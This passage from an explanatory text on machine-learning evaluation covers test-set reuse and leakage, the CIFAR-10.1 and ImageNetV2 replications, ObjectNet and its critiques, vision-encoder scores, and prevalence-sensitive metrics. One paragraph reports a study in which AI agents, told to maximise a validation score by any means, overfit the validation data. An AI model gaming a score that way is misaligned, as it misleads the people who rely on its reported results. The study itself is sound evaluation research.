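Another way to check for leaked questions is to alter them. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and changes their requirements or starting code. In a rerun by Qin and colleagues, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered tasks, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drop is an upper estimate of how much familiarity with the originals helped. To separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty, researchers would need a model that had definitely not trained on the originals, or new tasks that people had found equally difficult.

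## Rebuilt test sets: why accuracy fell on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) for almost ten years. They kept the design choices that raised test scores and built on one another's best models, so each new model depended on the scores of earlier ones. If this adaptive reuse of the test sets had fitted the models to those particular images, their accuracy should fall on new images collected in the same way.

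### What reuse can do in the worst case

Hoeffding's inequality can cover k models at once if they are fixed in advance, without using their test scores. Replacing the failure probability of 0.05 with 0.05/k gives a margin that holds for all of them together. With 10,000 test items, the margin is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million.

Choosing by score breaks this guarantee. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team that knows none of the answers submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. The scores differ from 50% by 0.4 points on average. The team flips every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that all the lists are slightly better than chance on this test, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list scores about 60% on this test but about 50% on any other set of questions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published an attack of this kind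 in 2015. Nobody develops image classifiers this way, so only experiments can show how much ordinary reuse inflates scores.

### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt the two test sets

CIFAR-10 consists of images that paid students picked from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 search keywords. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes. These keywords cover more than 95% of the dataset. The mix is odd in places; for example, the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber".

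One author then followed the students' original instructions to pick about 9,000 unused images, and a second author rejected any unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original keyword proportions and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no model on the new test set, now known as CIFAR-10.1, until it was complete.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did the same for ImageNet's validation set, which most papers use as a test set. They collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded in about the same period as the originals. As in the original project, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged whether each photograph showed its class. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has ten images per class.

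### Three parts of the gap

Let P be the distribution behind the old test set and Q the one behind the new test set. For any model,

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on P) + (accuracy on P − accuracy on Q) + (accuracy on Q − new score).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which reusing the old test set has inflated its score. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any difference between the two collections. The third is the sampling gap, the chance variation in which images were drawn for the new test set. Because no model depends on the new images, ordinary confidence intervals apply to the third bracket. At 90% accuracy, the 95% interval for the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, and the interval for ImageNetV2 is narrower still. Drops of 8 or 11 points are far too large to be sampling error.

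The other two gaps can't be separated using one model's scores, so Recht and colleagues compared many models from a decade of research. Later models came from more tuning on the same test images. If that tuning had inflated their scores, their gains over earlier models should shrink or vanish on the new images. On a plot of new accuracy against old, the points for later models would flatten out, with a slope below 1.

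### The results, and the case against overfitting

All the models lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Dataset | Old score | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
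| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The rankings barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and on ImageNet the old leader came third, level to one decimal place with the new leader. In both cases a straight line fits the scores well:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy has a 95% interval of 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The best model beat ResNet-110 by 4.9 points on the old images and 10.3 on the new. If reusing the test set had caused overfitting, gains should have been smaller on the new images, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drops mainly to the distribution gap between the old and new test sets.

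This argument has weaknesses. Recht and colleagues point out that reusing the test set could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Weak models also lose more points than strong ones on a harder test set, which could hide some overfitting in the later models. The comparison also depends on whether it uses accuracy or error rate. The best CIFAR-10 model lost the fewest points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the error rate of the random-features model did not quite double.

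*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* also reports an experiment that avoids these problems by using only old images. The team divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts, retrained three models on four of the parts plus the official test set, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each part. If years of competing on the official test images had inflated scores, accuracy on the held-out training images should have been lower. It was slightly higher for all three models. The five-part average was 93.8% against an official 93.0% for a VGG network, 96.2% against 95.9% for a Wide ResNet, and 97.3% against 97.1% for a Shake-Shake network.

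The team also ruled out some simpler causes of the drop. They estimated that about 8% of the old test set were near-copies of training images, which could account for at most one percentage point of the drop. Retuning a VGG network over a grid of settings raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.25% to 85.84%.

### How much tuning on the test set inflates scores

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly by training 36,000 models. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from one pool of data and trained 30 models of the same architecture with random hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix before training. They then selected the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score. The inflation is the difference between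 these two models' test scores.

The gain from tuning on the test set instead of on validation data averaged between 0.08 and 0.18 points for the eight architectures on CIFAR-10. On RTE, a small language-understanding dataset, it ranged from 1.3 to 2.8 points. When the researchers tuned every architecture on the test set, the ranking matched the one from validation tuning on three of the five benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of neighbours with nearly equal scores swapped places. Tuning only one model on the test set distorted the ranking more, often moving that model past a competitor on benchmarks other than CIFAR-10. The study's search of thirty random settings was also much weaker than ten years of competition, in which each team learns from earlier results.

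Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer an explanation for why ordinary test set reuse does so little damage. If someone can rebuild a model from the training data and a short description, the test scores can have influenced the rebuilt model only through that description. The number of possible descriptions then replaces k in the margin above, and the margin grows only with the logarithm of that number.

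To test this, they had an AI agent search for good models using validation scores. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the model from the summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, models rebuilt from 32-token summaries largely matched the original performance. They also gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data, but this advantage disappeared when another agent worked from a short summary.

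Leaderboards that report several scores for each model may be easier to overfit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test-set size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria also grows logarithmically with the number of submissions, the worst-case size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, because a new model can be the best in many different ways.

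Allouah and Duchi then attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards with five to ten tasks each. The attack generated random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. When it showed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

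### How the choice of images moved the ImageNet score

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues traced much of the distribution gap to the way they selected images. They showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to mark those that belonged to a named class. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who marked it. The grids also included original ImageNet images, whose average selection frequency was 71%. The team built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from all three by hand.

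| Test set | How the team chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The images with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

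The drops reported above for ImageNetV2 come from MatchedFrequency. Accuracy varies by 14 points across the three test sets, about as much as it varies on the old images across all convolutional networks published after AlexNet. If tested only on TopImages, models would have appeared to do slightly better on new images.

In the first row, models scored almost 12 points lower on the MatchedFrequency images than on the originals, even though the workers' votes suggested that the new images were at least as easy to recognise.

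### Noise in the selection statistic

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because ten votes give only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency. They compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as the always-heads coins, but on later flips they will land heads only half the time.

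The Flickr candidates were like pile B, because nobody had filtered them, while the ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. When a candidate matched an ImageNet image's votes, the candidate's votes were therefore more likely to overstate its true selection frequency. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution among candidates (mean 50%) and a Beta(3, 2) distribution among ImageNet images (mean 60%). If a candidate and an ImageNet image each get eight votes out of ten, their expected true frequencies are 71% and 73%. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + 4) of the matched test set follows the ImageNet distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered one. With ten workers, the unfiltered share is 29%.

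Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images, which had appeared to lead by two points, now trailed by more than four. The team had also screened its workers and paid them more, which probably explains why both averages rose. But the bias also shows up in the 2019 team's own votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

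To find how much of the drop comes from selection, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match the selection frequencies of the originals. Reweighting by the 40-worker votes cut the gap, averaged over models, from 11.7 points to 5.7, but these votes are noisy too. A standard statistical correction for that noise reduced the gap to 4.6, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Their main result uses the last figure, so selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or 69%. By the simplest of the three methods, which they expect to understate the effect, it accounts for about half. On any of these estimates, selection bias is the largest known cause of the drop.

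The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting. They could also come from a change in what workers accept as a good example of a class, since the original images had to satisfy workers in both periods and the new images only had to satisfy the later group. The correction also changes the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the argument based on it. The adjusted ImageNet results still show no sharply diminishing returns, but they no longer show later models gaining more on the new images than on the old ones.

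### A shifted test set or a harder one

A test set can be harder simply because it has more of the kinds of images that models already got wrong in the old one. This is still a distribution shift, because the mix of inputs has changed. The 2018 paper gives a simple model of this. Suppose every classifier is wrong ten times as often on hard images as on easy ones, and the share of hard images rises from 5% to 16%. Every classifier's error rate is then multiplied by (0.84 + 1.6) / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 1.7. The ranking stays the same, and the slope between old and new accuracy is 1.7, as it was on CIFAR-10.

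This accounts for only part of the drop, however. It would raise ResNet-110's error rate from 6.5% to 10.9%, but the rate actually rose to 14.8%. Recht and colleagues use the model to illustrate how such a line could arise.

If a test set contains unfamiliar kinds of images, training on some of them should help. The 2018 team added 1,010 of the new CIFAR-10 images to the training set and tested a VGG network on the other 1,011. The network scored 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. This suggests that the new images were not very different in kind from the original ones, although the 1,010 images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set. Images that are hard for models need not be hard for people. In a small check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the hardest new images as on the hardest old ones.

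A second rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2, also came from Tiny Images but had different annotators, and Miller and colleagues attribute its shift to changes in how people filtered the images. *Deephys* (2023), which examines what individual units in a network respond to, reports accuracy about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2. It found that the units responded to almost the same features as on CIFAR-10, but that CIFAR-10.2 had many more mislabelled and difficult images. A model that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong, so better generalisation would not recover the accuracy lost to those images.

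Another way to estimate difficulty is to test models that have not trained on either distribution. *AdaLoop* (Han, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VisRO, a benchmark of computer-generated visual puzzles such as mazes and metro maps. Puzzles in its OOD split are larger than those in the ID split, follow new generation rules or look different. The scores below are averages over six tasks. The first three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no training on VisRO. The last two are small open models that Han and colleagues fine-tuned on puzzles like those in the ID split.

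| Model | Fine-tuned on VisRO | ID | OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | 86.1% | 74.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 82.2% | 71.4% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 62.8% | 40.0% | 22.8 |
| PaliGemma 2 | Yes | 62.6% | 31.5% | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 49.9% | 23.9% | 26.0 |

The first three models had no training on VisRO, so their drops mostly reflect harder puzzles. A failure to generalise beyond the fine-tuning data probably explains only part of PaliGemma 2's 31-point drop, because Claude Opus 5.5, which has almost the same ID score, lost 23 points without any fine-tuning. The difference of about 8 points is a rough estimate of how much the shift itself lowered PaliGemma 2's score. This estimate is very uncertain because Han and colleagues tested the three large models on only 360 puzzles per split, which alone gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and because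 the two models differ in many other ways.

The effect of difficulty on the task scores depends heavily on the model. In Flow Free, a puzzle about coloured pipes, the OOD items have new path layouts and a new look. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 95% to 90%, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 95% to 100%. In 3D block counting, the OOD structures are larger and contain more blocks. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 65% to 8%, while GPT-6 Astra fell only from 93% to 88%. No single allowance for difficulty would be right for both models. The same problem affects any comparison with a test set built to be different, such as ObjectNet.

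## ObjectNet: a test set built to differ from the training data

In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released a test set that differs from ImageNet on purpose, and they recorded how. The teams that rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had instead tried to copy the original distribution, and it took further work to trace the accidental differences. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of household objects that paid workers took in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions about the room, the object's position and the camera angle. Leading ImageNet models were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

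### Why web photographs show typical rooms and poses

Most large image datasets come from websites such as Flickr, where people upload pictures they want others to see. Few people share a photograph of a frying pan on a bed, or of a chair lying on its side in bad light. According to Barbu and colleagues, the datasets therefore lack many backgrounds, rotations, lighting conditions and unusual examples of each object. When such a dataset is split at random, the test set has the same omissions as the training set.

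Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of frying pans and pillows, and 90% of the frying pans but only 5% of the pillows are in kitchens. A model that answers "frying pan" for kitchens and "pillow" for other rooms is right on 90% of the pans and 95% of the pillows, or 92.5% overall, without recognising either object. If the photographers instead choose at random between a kitchen and three other rooms, a quarter of each class is in a kitchen on average, and the same model is right on 25% of the pans and 75% of the pillows, or 50% overall. Random assignment removes the link between room and object, just as it removes the link between treatment and patients' characteristics in a medical trial.

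### How the team collected the photographs

The team began with 420 classes of common household objects. It dropped 55 that workers could not easily move (such as beds), safely photograph (such as fire alarms) or agree on (such as armbands), and 52 that were too rare, such as golf clubs. This left 313 classes.

Workers on Mechanical Turk received a list of ten objects and picked one that they had at home, or asked for another ten. The software offered scarce objects more often, so the classes ended up at roughly similar sizes, with about 160 images each. It then assigned each photograph:

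- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom);
- one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees);
- one of 50 rotations of the object.

The worker's phone showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning from its usual position to the assigned one. The worker carried the object to the right room, lined it up with the box and took the picture. Most objects ended up within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. Except for forks and spoons, workers received a written name and no picture of the object, so that they would not look for one that resembled an example. Each photograph took about a minute and a half and, at about $10 an hour, cost roughly 25 cents.

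5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs. The team checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object. About 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have photographed objects against the same background. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some photographs had more than one fault. The screen photographs would have raised scores, because models recognise them easily. To avoid keeping only easy images, the team told its checkers to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the rules. This also let through some doubtful images, which critics later objected to.

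### Which part of the i.i.d. assumption ObjectNet breaks

ObjectNet breaks the assumption that training and test items are identically distributed. An upside-down teapot is still a teapot, so the change is mostly a covariate shift.

ObjectNet is designed to keep its test images independent of the models being tested. It has no training set, so no random split can put photographs of the same kitchen in both the training and test data. Its licence forbids using its images to update a model's parameters. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove before running a model. The border makes ObjectNet images easy to identify if they turn up in a training set. Barbu and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers discovered that a popular dataset of bird photographs overlapped with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results.

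ObjectNet's images are not fully independent, because each worker sent in 16 photographs on average, usually from one home and one phone. The classes it shares with ImageNet have 18,574 images. At 29% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval that treats these images as independent is about 0.7 points either way. Even if every worker had supplied 16 of them, and the model got each worker's images all right or all wrong, the interval would be only about 2.6 points either way, so sampling noise can't explain a 40-point drop.

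### The results in 2019

ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six models trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018), on these classes with no further training. All six were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. The drop was just as large in top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses. Models with higher ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores was no smaller for the newer models.

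ResNet-152 labelled 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 60–80% on plungers, safety pins and drills to under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Seven people who named the objects in the photographs scored about 95%, though that figure was preliminary. The images that people consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of an object or were taken from angles that hid its shape.

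The team also tested whether the models only needed some examples in ObjectNet's style. It made a one-time exception to its ban on training with ObjectNet and retrained just the last layer of ResNet-152, which converts the network's internal features into class scores.

| Training images per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
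| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average on eleven other datasets, compared with 10 points on ObjectNet. The comparison is loose, because the gains on the other datasets seem to start from a classifier trained on one image per class. Still, a new last layer can only recombine features the network has already learned, and 64 images per class were not enough to reach even AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. This suggests that features learned from ImageNet separate household objects poorly when the objects are in unusual positions. Mislabelled or ambiguous images would also lower accuracy. The paper doesn't explain how the team divided the images between retraining and testing. If it divided them at random, photographs from the same home were in both sets, and the 50% accuracy is too optimistic.

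### How much room, rotation and viewpoint matter

Every photograph has a recorded room, rotation and viewpoint, so Barbu and colleagues could measure how each factor affected accuracy. For ResNet-152, they calculated the accuracy for every class in each condition, ranked the conditions from best to worst within the class, and averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. The best and worst conditions differed by about 15 percentage points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They concluded that these three factors account for much of the drop in accuracy.

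However, ranking the conditions by their scores creates a gap even if the conditions make no difference. Suppose ResNet-152 had 29% accuracy in every room. A class with 164 images has about 41 per room, so the measured accuracy in each room has a standard deviation of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 41), or about 7 points. With four rooms, the best measured accuracy exceeds the worst by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, which is nearly 15 points. With three viewpoints and about 55 images each, the average gap is about 10 points. These figures are slightly too high, because accuracy varies less by chance in very easy or very hard classes, but chance could still account for most of the reported gap between rooms.

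The room could still matter, perhaps differently for each class, but this analysis can't show whether it does. A better one would rank the rooms on half of the images and measure the gap on the other half.

The same problem affects another of the team's findings, that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if only the better-performing conditions are kept. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and each class has only about 160 images. If the team used the same images to choose the conditions and to measure the accuracy, part of the recovery came from selecting lucky results, as happens when someone reports the best of 20 models on one test set.

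### Borji's reanalysis: cropping to the labelled object

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the 2019 test confused recognising a single object with picking out one object among several. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, often in close-up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several. If a photograph labelled "banana" also shows a bowl, the test counts the answer "bowl" as an error. Top-5 accuracy only partly solves this, because a cluttered scene can contain more than five things.

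Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran models on the contents of the box. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, reports two comparisons:

| Cropped images compared with | Models | Gain from cropping |
|---|---|---|
| The whole-image scores published in 2019 | 3 | about 10–15 points |
| Whole-image scores from Borji's own code | 6 | about 20–30 points |

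The gains differ because Borji's whole-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because the 2019 team averaged each model's predictions over several altered copies of an image and Borji did not. The second comparison isolates the effect of cropping better because only the cropping changes, but its whole-image scores are probably lower than a more careful test would give. Borji estimates that even adding 30 points to the 2019 scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

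Cropping removes other objects that the model might identify instead, removes most of the room, and enlarges the object, because these networks resize every input to the same dimensions. Only the first change addresses a flaw in the labels. A model that fails because the object is small or the room is unusual has still failed to recognise the object. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%, but the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

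Cropping also helps when there is no shift. In another experiment, Borji trained a small network on ten classes from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tested it on the same kind of image it was trained on. It scored 66.9% with whole images, 78% with images cropped to the object's bounding box, and 80.3% with only the object's outline on a dark background. The test had only 300 images, but it suggests that cropping would raise ImageNet scores too. If so, comparing cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet images would make the remaining gap look smaller than it is.

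Borji also found problems that cropping can't fix. Some labels were wrong, and some objects were hidden by a hand or dim light, or recognisable only by reading the packaging. Several classes, such as rulers, spatulas, pens and matches, are easy to confuse. Borji gives examples but no count, so the share of the gap due to bad images is unknown. The 95% human score suggests that bad images are a small minority, but those people were listing the objects in a scene, which is easier than matching a single label.

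The two sides also describe the photographs differently. Barbu and colleagues write that the objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden, and that many of the backgrounds are not especially cluttered. Borji considered the photographs more cluttered than ImageNet images, but acknowledged in 2020 that this was an impression rather than a measurement.

The drop of 40 to 45 points therefore shows how much worse these six models would do on uncropped photographs like the ones in ObjectNet, which is what matters to the developer of a phone app whose users don't draw boxes around objects. It overstates how badly the models cope with unusual poses, because it also includes the effects of clutter, small objects and labels that name only one thing in the picture.

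Neither figure predicts accuracy for ordinary users, because ObjectNet gives every assigned rotation equal weight, while people photograph upright chairs far more often than upturned ones. Suppose a model is right on 75% of ordinary photographs and 29% of photographs like ObjectNet's. If 20% of a user's photographs are like ObjectNet's, accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 29, or about 66%. If 5% are, accuracy is about 73%. Because ObjectNet records the conditions of each photograph, a developer who knows how often those conditions occur in use can reweight the results to match.

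### Scores of vision encoders from 2025

The models tested in 2019 had trained only on ImageNet. Many newer systems use a vision encoder, a network that trains on a very large collection of images and then supplies features for other tasks. Researchers test encoders on ObjectNet in two main ways.

The first is a linear probe, in which researchers freeze the encoder and train a single layer on ImageNet to turn its features into class scores. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduces an encoder trained on images without captions or labels, compares it with several others:

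| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet minus ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 9.1 points |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 points |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% | 10.5 points |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% | 20.9 points |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% | 30.3 points |

For the best three encoders, the gap is 9 to 11 points, about a quarter of the 2019 gap. The true gap is probably slightly smaller, because these ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, and the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet are a little harder than average.

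ResNet-152 scored 67% on ImageNetV2, which was rebuilt to match the original test set, and 29% on ObjectNet, which was designed to differ from it. The best three encoders score only 1 to 3 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNetV2.

ImageNet scores alone would not have shown which encoders had improved. Perception Encoder leads Franca by 4.5 points on ImageNet but by almost 26 on ObjectNet. The size and variety of the web images used in training explain much but not all of the recent progress, since DINOv3 and DINOv2 differ by 12.6 points on ObjectNet and both were trained without captions.

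The second method is zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled training images. An encoder trained on images paired with captions compares a photograph with the written name of each class and picks the closest match. The scores below come from *SigLIP 2* (2025) and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's CLIP is an earlier encoder of this type.

| Encoder and size | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
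|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 68.3% | 55.3% | – |
| CLIP, large | 75.5% | 69.9% | – |
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder, giant | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

The smaller CLIP scored 13 points higher on ImageNet than on ObjectNet, while the largest encoders score about 3 points higher on ObjectNet. On ImageNet, an encoder chooses among 1,000 names, including five kinds of turtle, but the standard version of ObjectNet has only 113 household objects, so the reversal doesn't show that these encoders find upturned chairs easier than upright ones. When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder's accuracy fell by 9 points. A fair measure of the gap would use the same 113 names for both sets of photographs. Recognition of ObjectNet images has still improved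 greatly, and the best encoder's zero-shot score is within 7 points of the human score on the 113 shared classes and within 16 points on the full set. Some of the remaining difference must come from wrong labels.

Developers have also begun using ObjectNet scores to refine their models, which makes the test less independent of the models it evaluates. Bolya and colleagues refined their training method while tracking the average score on six test sets, including ObjectNet. Cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images more heavily raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.4 points. They also tested each encoder with two ways of resizing images and reported the higher score for each dataset. The licence bans training on ObjectNet images, but not using the scores to make choices like these. Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that such choices usually inflate scores only slightly. Barbu and colleagues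 foresaw the problem and automated their collection system so that they could replace the photographs regularly.

### What ObjectNet leaves out

ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a worker could safely pick up and turn. It has no live animals, cars, heavy furniture or wall fixtures, so its scores are weak evidence about performance on street scenes or wildlife photographs. The team controlled three properties and left lighting, clutter and hidden objects for future versions.

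Random assignment also didn't remove every link between an object and its surroundings. Some objects are hard to balance in certain positions, so the actual rotations are less even than the assigned ones and still depend partly on the class. Workers hold some objects more often than others, and some classes tend to come in particular colours. The software set which way clothes and other soft items faced but not how they were folded.

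The software also did not choose the homes. *DINOv3* separately tests its encoder on images grouped by household income and reports a score of 90.9 for the high-income group and 69.6 for the low-income group. That 21-point gap is about twice the same encoder's gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet.

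## Uneven test sets: class balance, prevalence and averages that hide groups

ObjectNet sets how many photographs each class and rotation has, and every test set has a mix of items, whether or not someone chose it. Changing the mix can change the same model's accuracy, because accuracy is an average weighted by how common each kind of item is in the test set.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose a test set has k classes. Class i makes up a share πᵢ of the items, and the model is right on a fraction aᵢ of them. Then

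accuracy = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + … + πₖaₖ.

Suppose a screening model detects 60% of sick people (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy people (its specificity). The table shows its results when the prevalence, the share of people screened who are sick, is 5% and when it is 40%.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people found | 300 | 2,400 |
| Sick people missed | 200 | 1,600 |
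| Healthy people cleared | 9,025 | 5,700 |
| False alarms | 475 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 93.25% | 81% |
| Accuracy of always answering "healthy" | 95% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Precision | 39% | 89% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

At 5% prevalence, the model is less accurate than a program that always answers "healthy" and so never finds a sick person. The model is more accurate only when prevalence exceeds about 7.7%. Its accuracy falls by 0.35 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence, because sick people, whom it often misses, replace healthy people, whom it usually classifies correctly.

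With two classes, accuracy lies between sensitivity and specificity. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, use this to check published results. If a paper reports all three figures, a reader can calculate the prevalence as (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity). For the second column, this is (81 − 95) / (60 − 95), or 40%. If the accuracy is outside the range, the three figures can't come from one test set at one threshold.

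These calculations assume a pure label shift, which is often only roughly true in medicine. A hospital ward has a higher proportion of sick people than a screening programme, but its patients may also have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

### What the class-aware metrics keep fixed

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of the per-class accuracies. It doesn't change with prevalence, and a model that always predicts the same class scores only 50% when there are two classes. However, it doesn't show which class has more errors. A model with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, but at 5% prevalence its accuracy is 61.75% and only 11% of its positive predictions are correct.

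Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right. In the screening example, 39% of the people the model flags are sick at the lower prevalence, and 89% at the higher one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of sick people found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of sick people missed. Macro-averaged F1 is the average of the F1 scores obtained by treating each class in turn as the positive one.

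Macro F1 gives small classes as much weight as large ones, so it helps reveal poor performance on a small class. In an example by Baygin and colleagues, three classes have 800, 150 and 50 items, and a classifier has 89% accuracy but a macro F1 of 0.707, because its F1 on the smallest class is only 0.444. Macro F1 still depends on the class mix, because precision depends on prevalence. The screening model's macro F1 rises from 0.72 to 0.79 when only the prevalence changes.

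These metrics need a threshold that turns the model's scores into answers, while AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) and average precision use only how the scores rank the cases. Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC because it compares one positive case with one negative case. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would also leave AUROC unchanged, but doctors who relied on those probabilities would then treat almost nobody.

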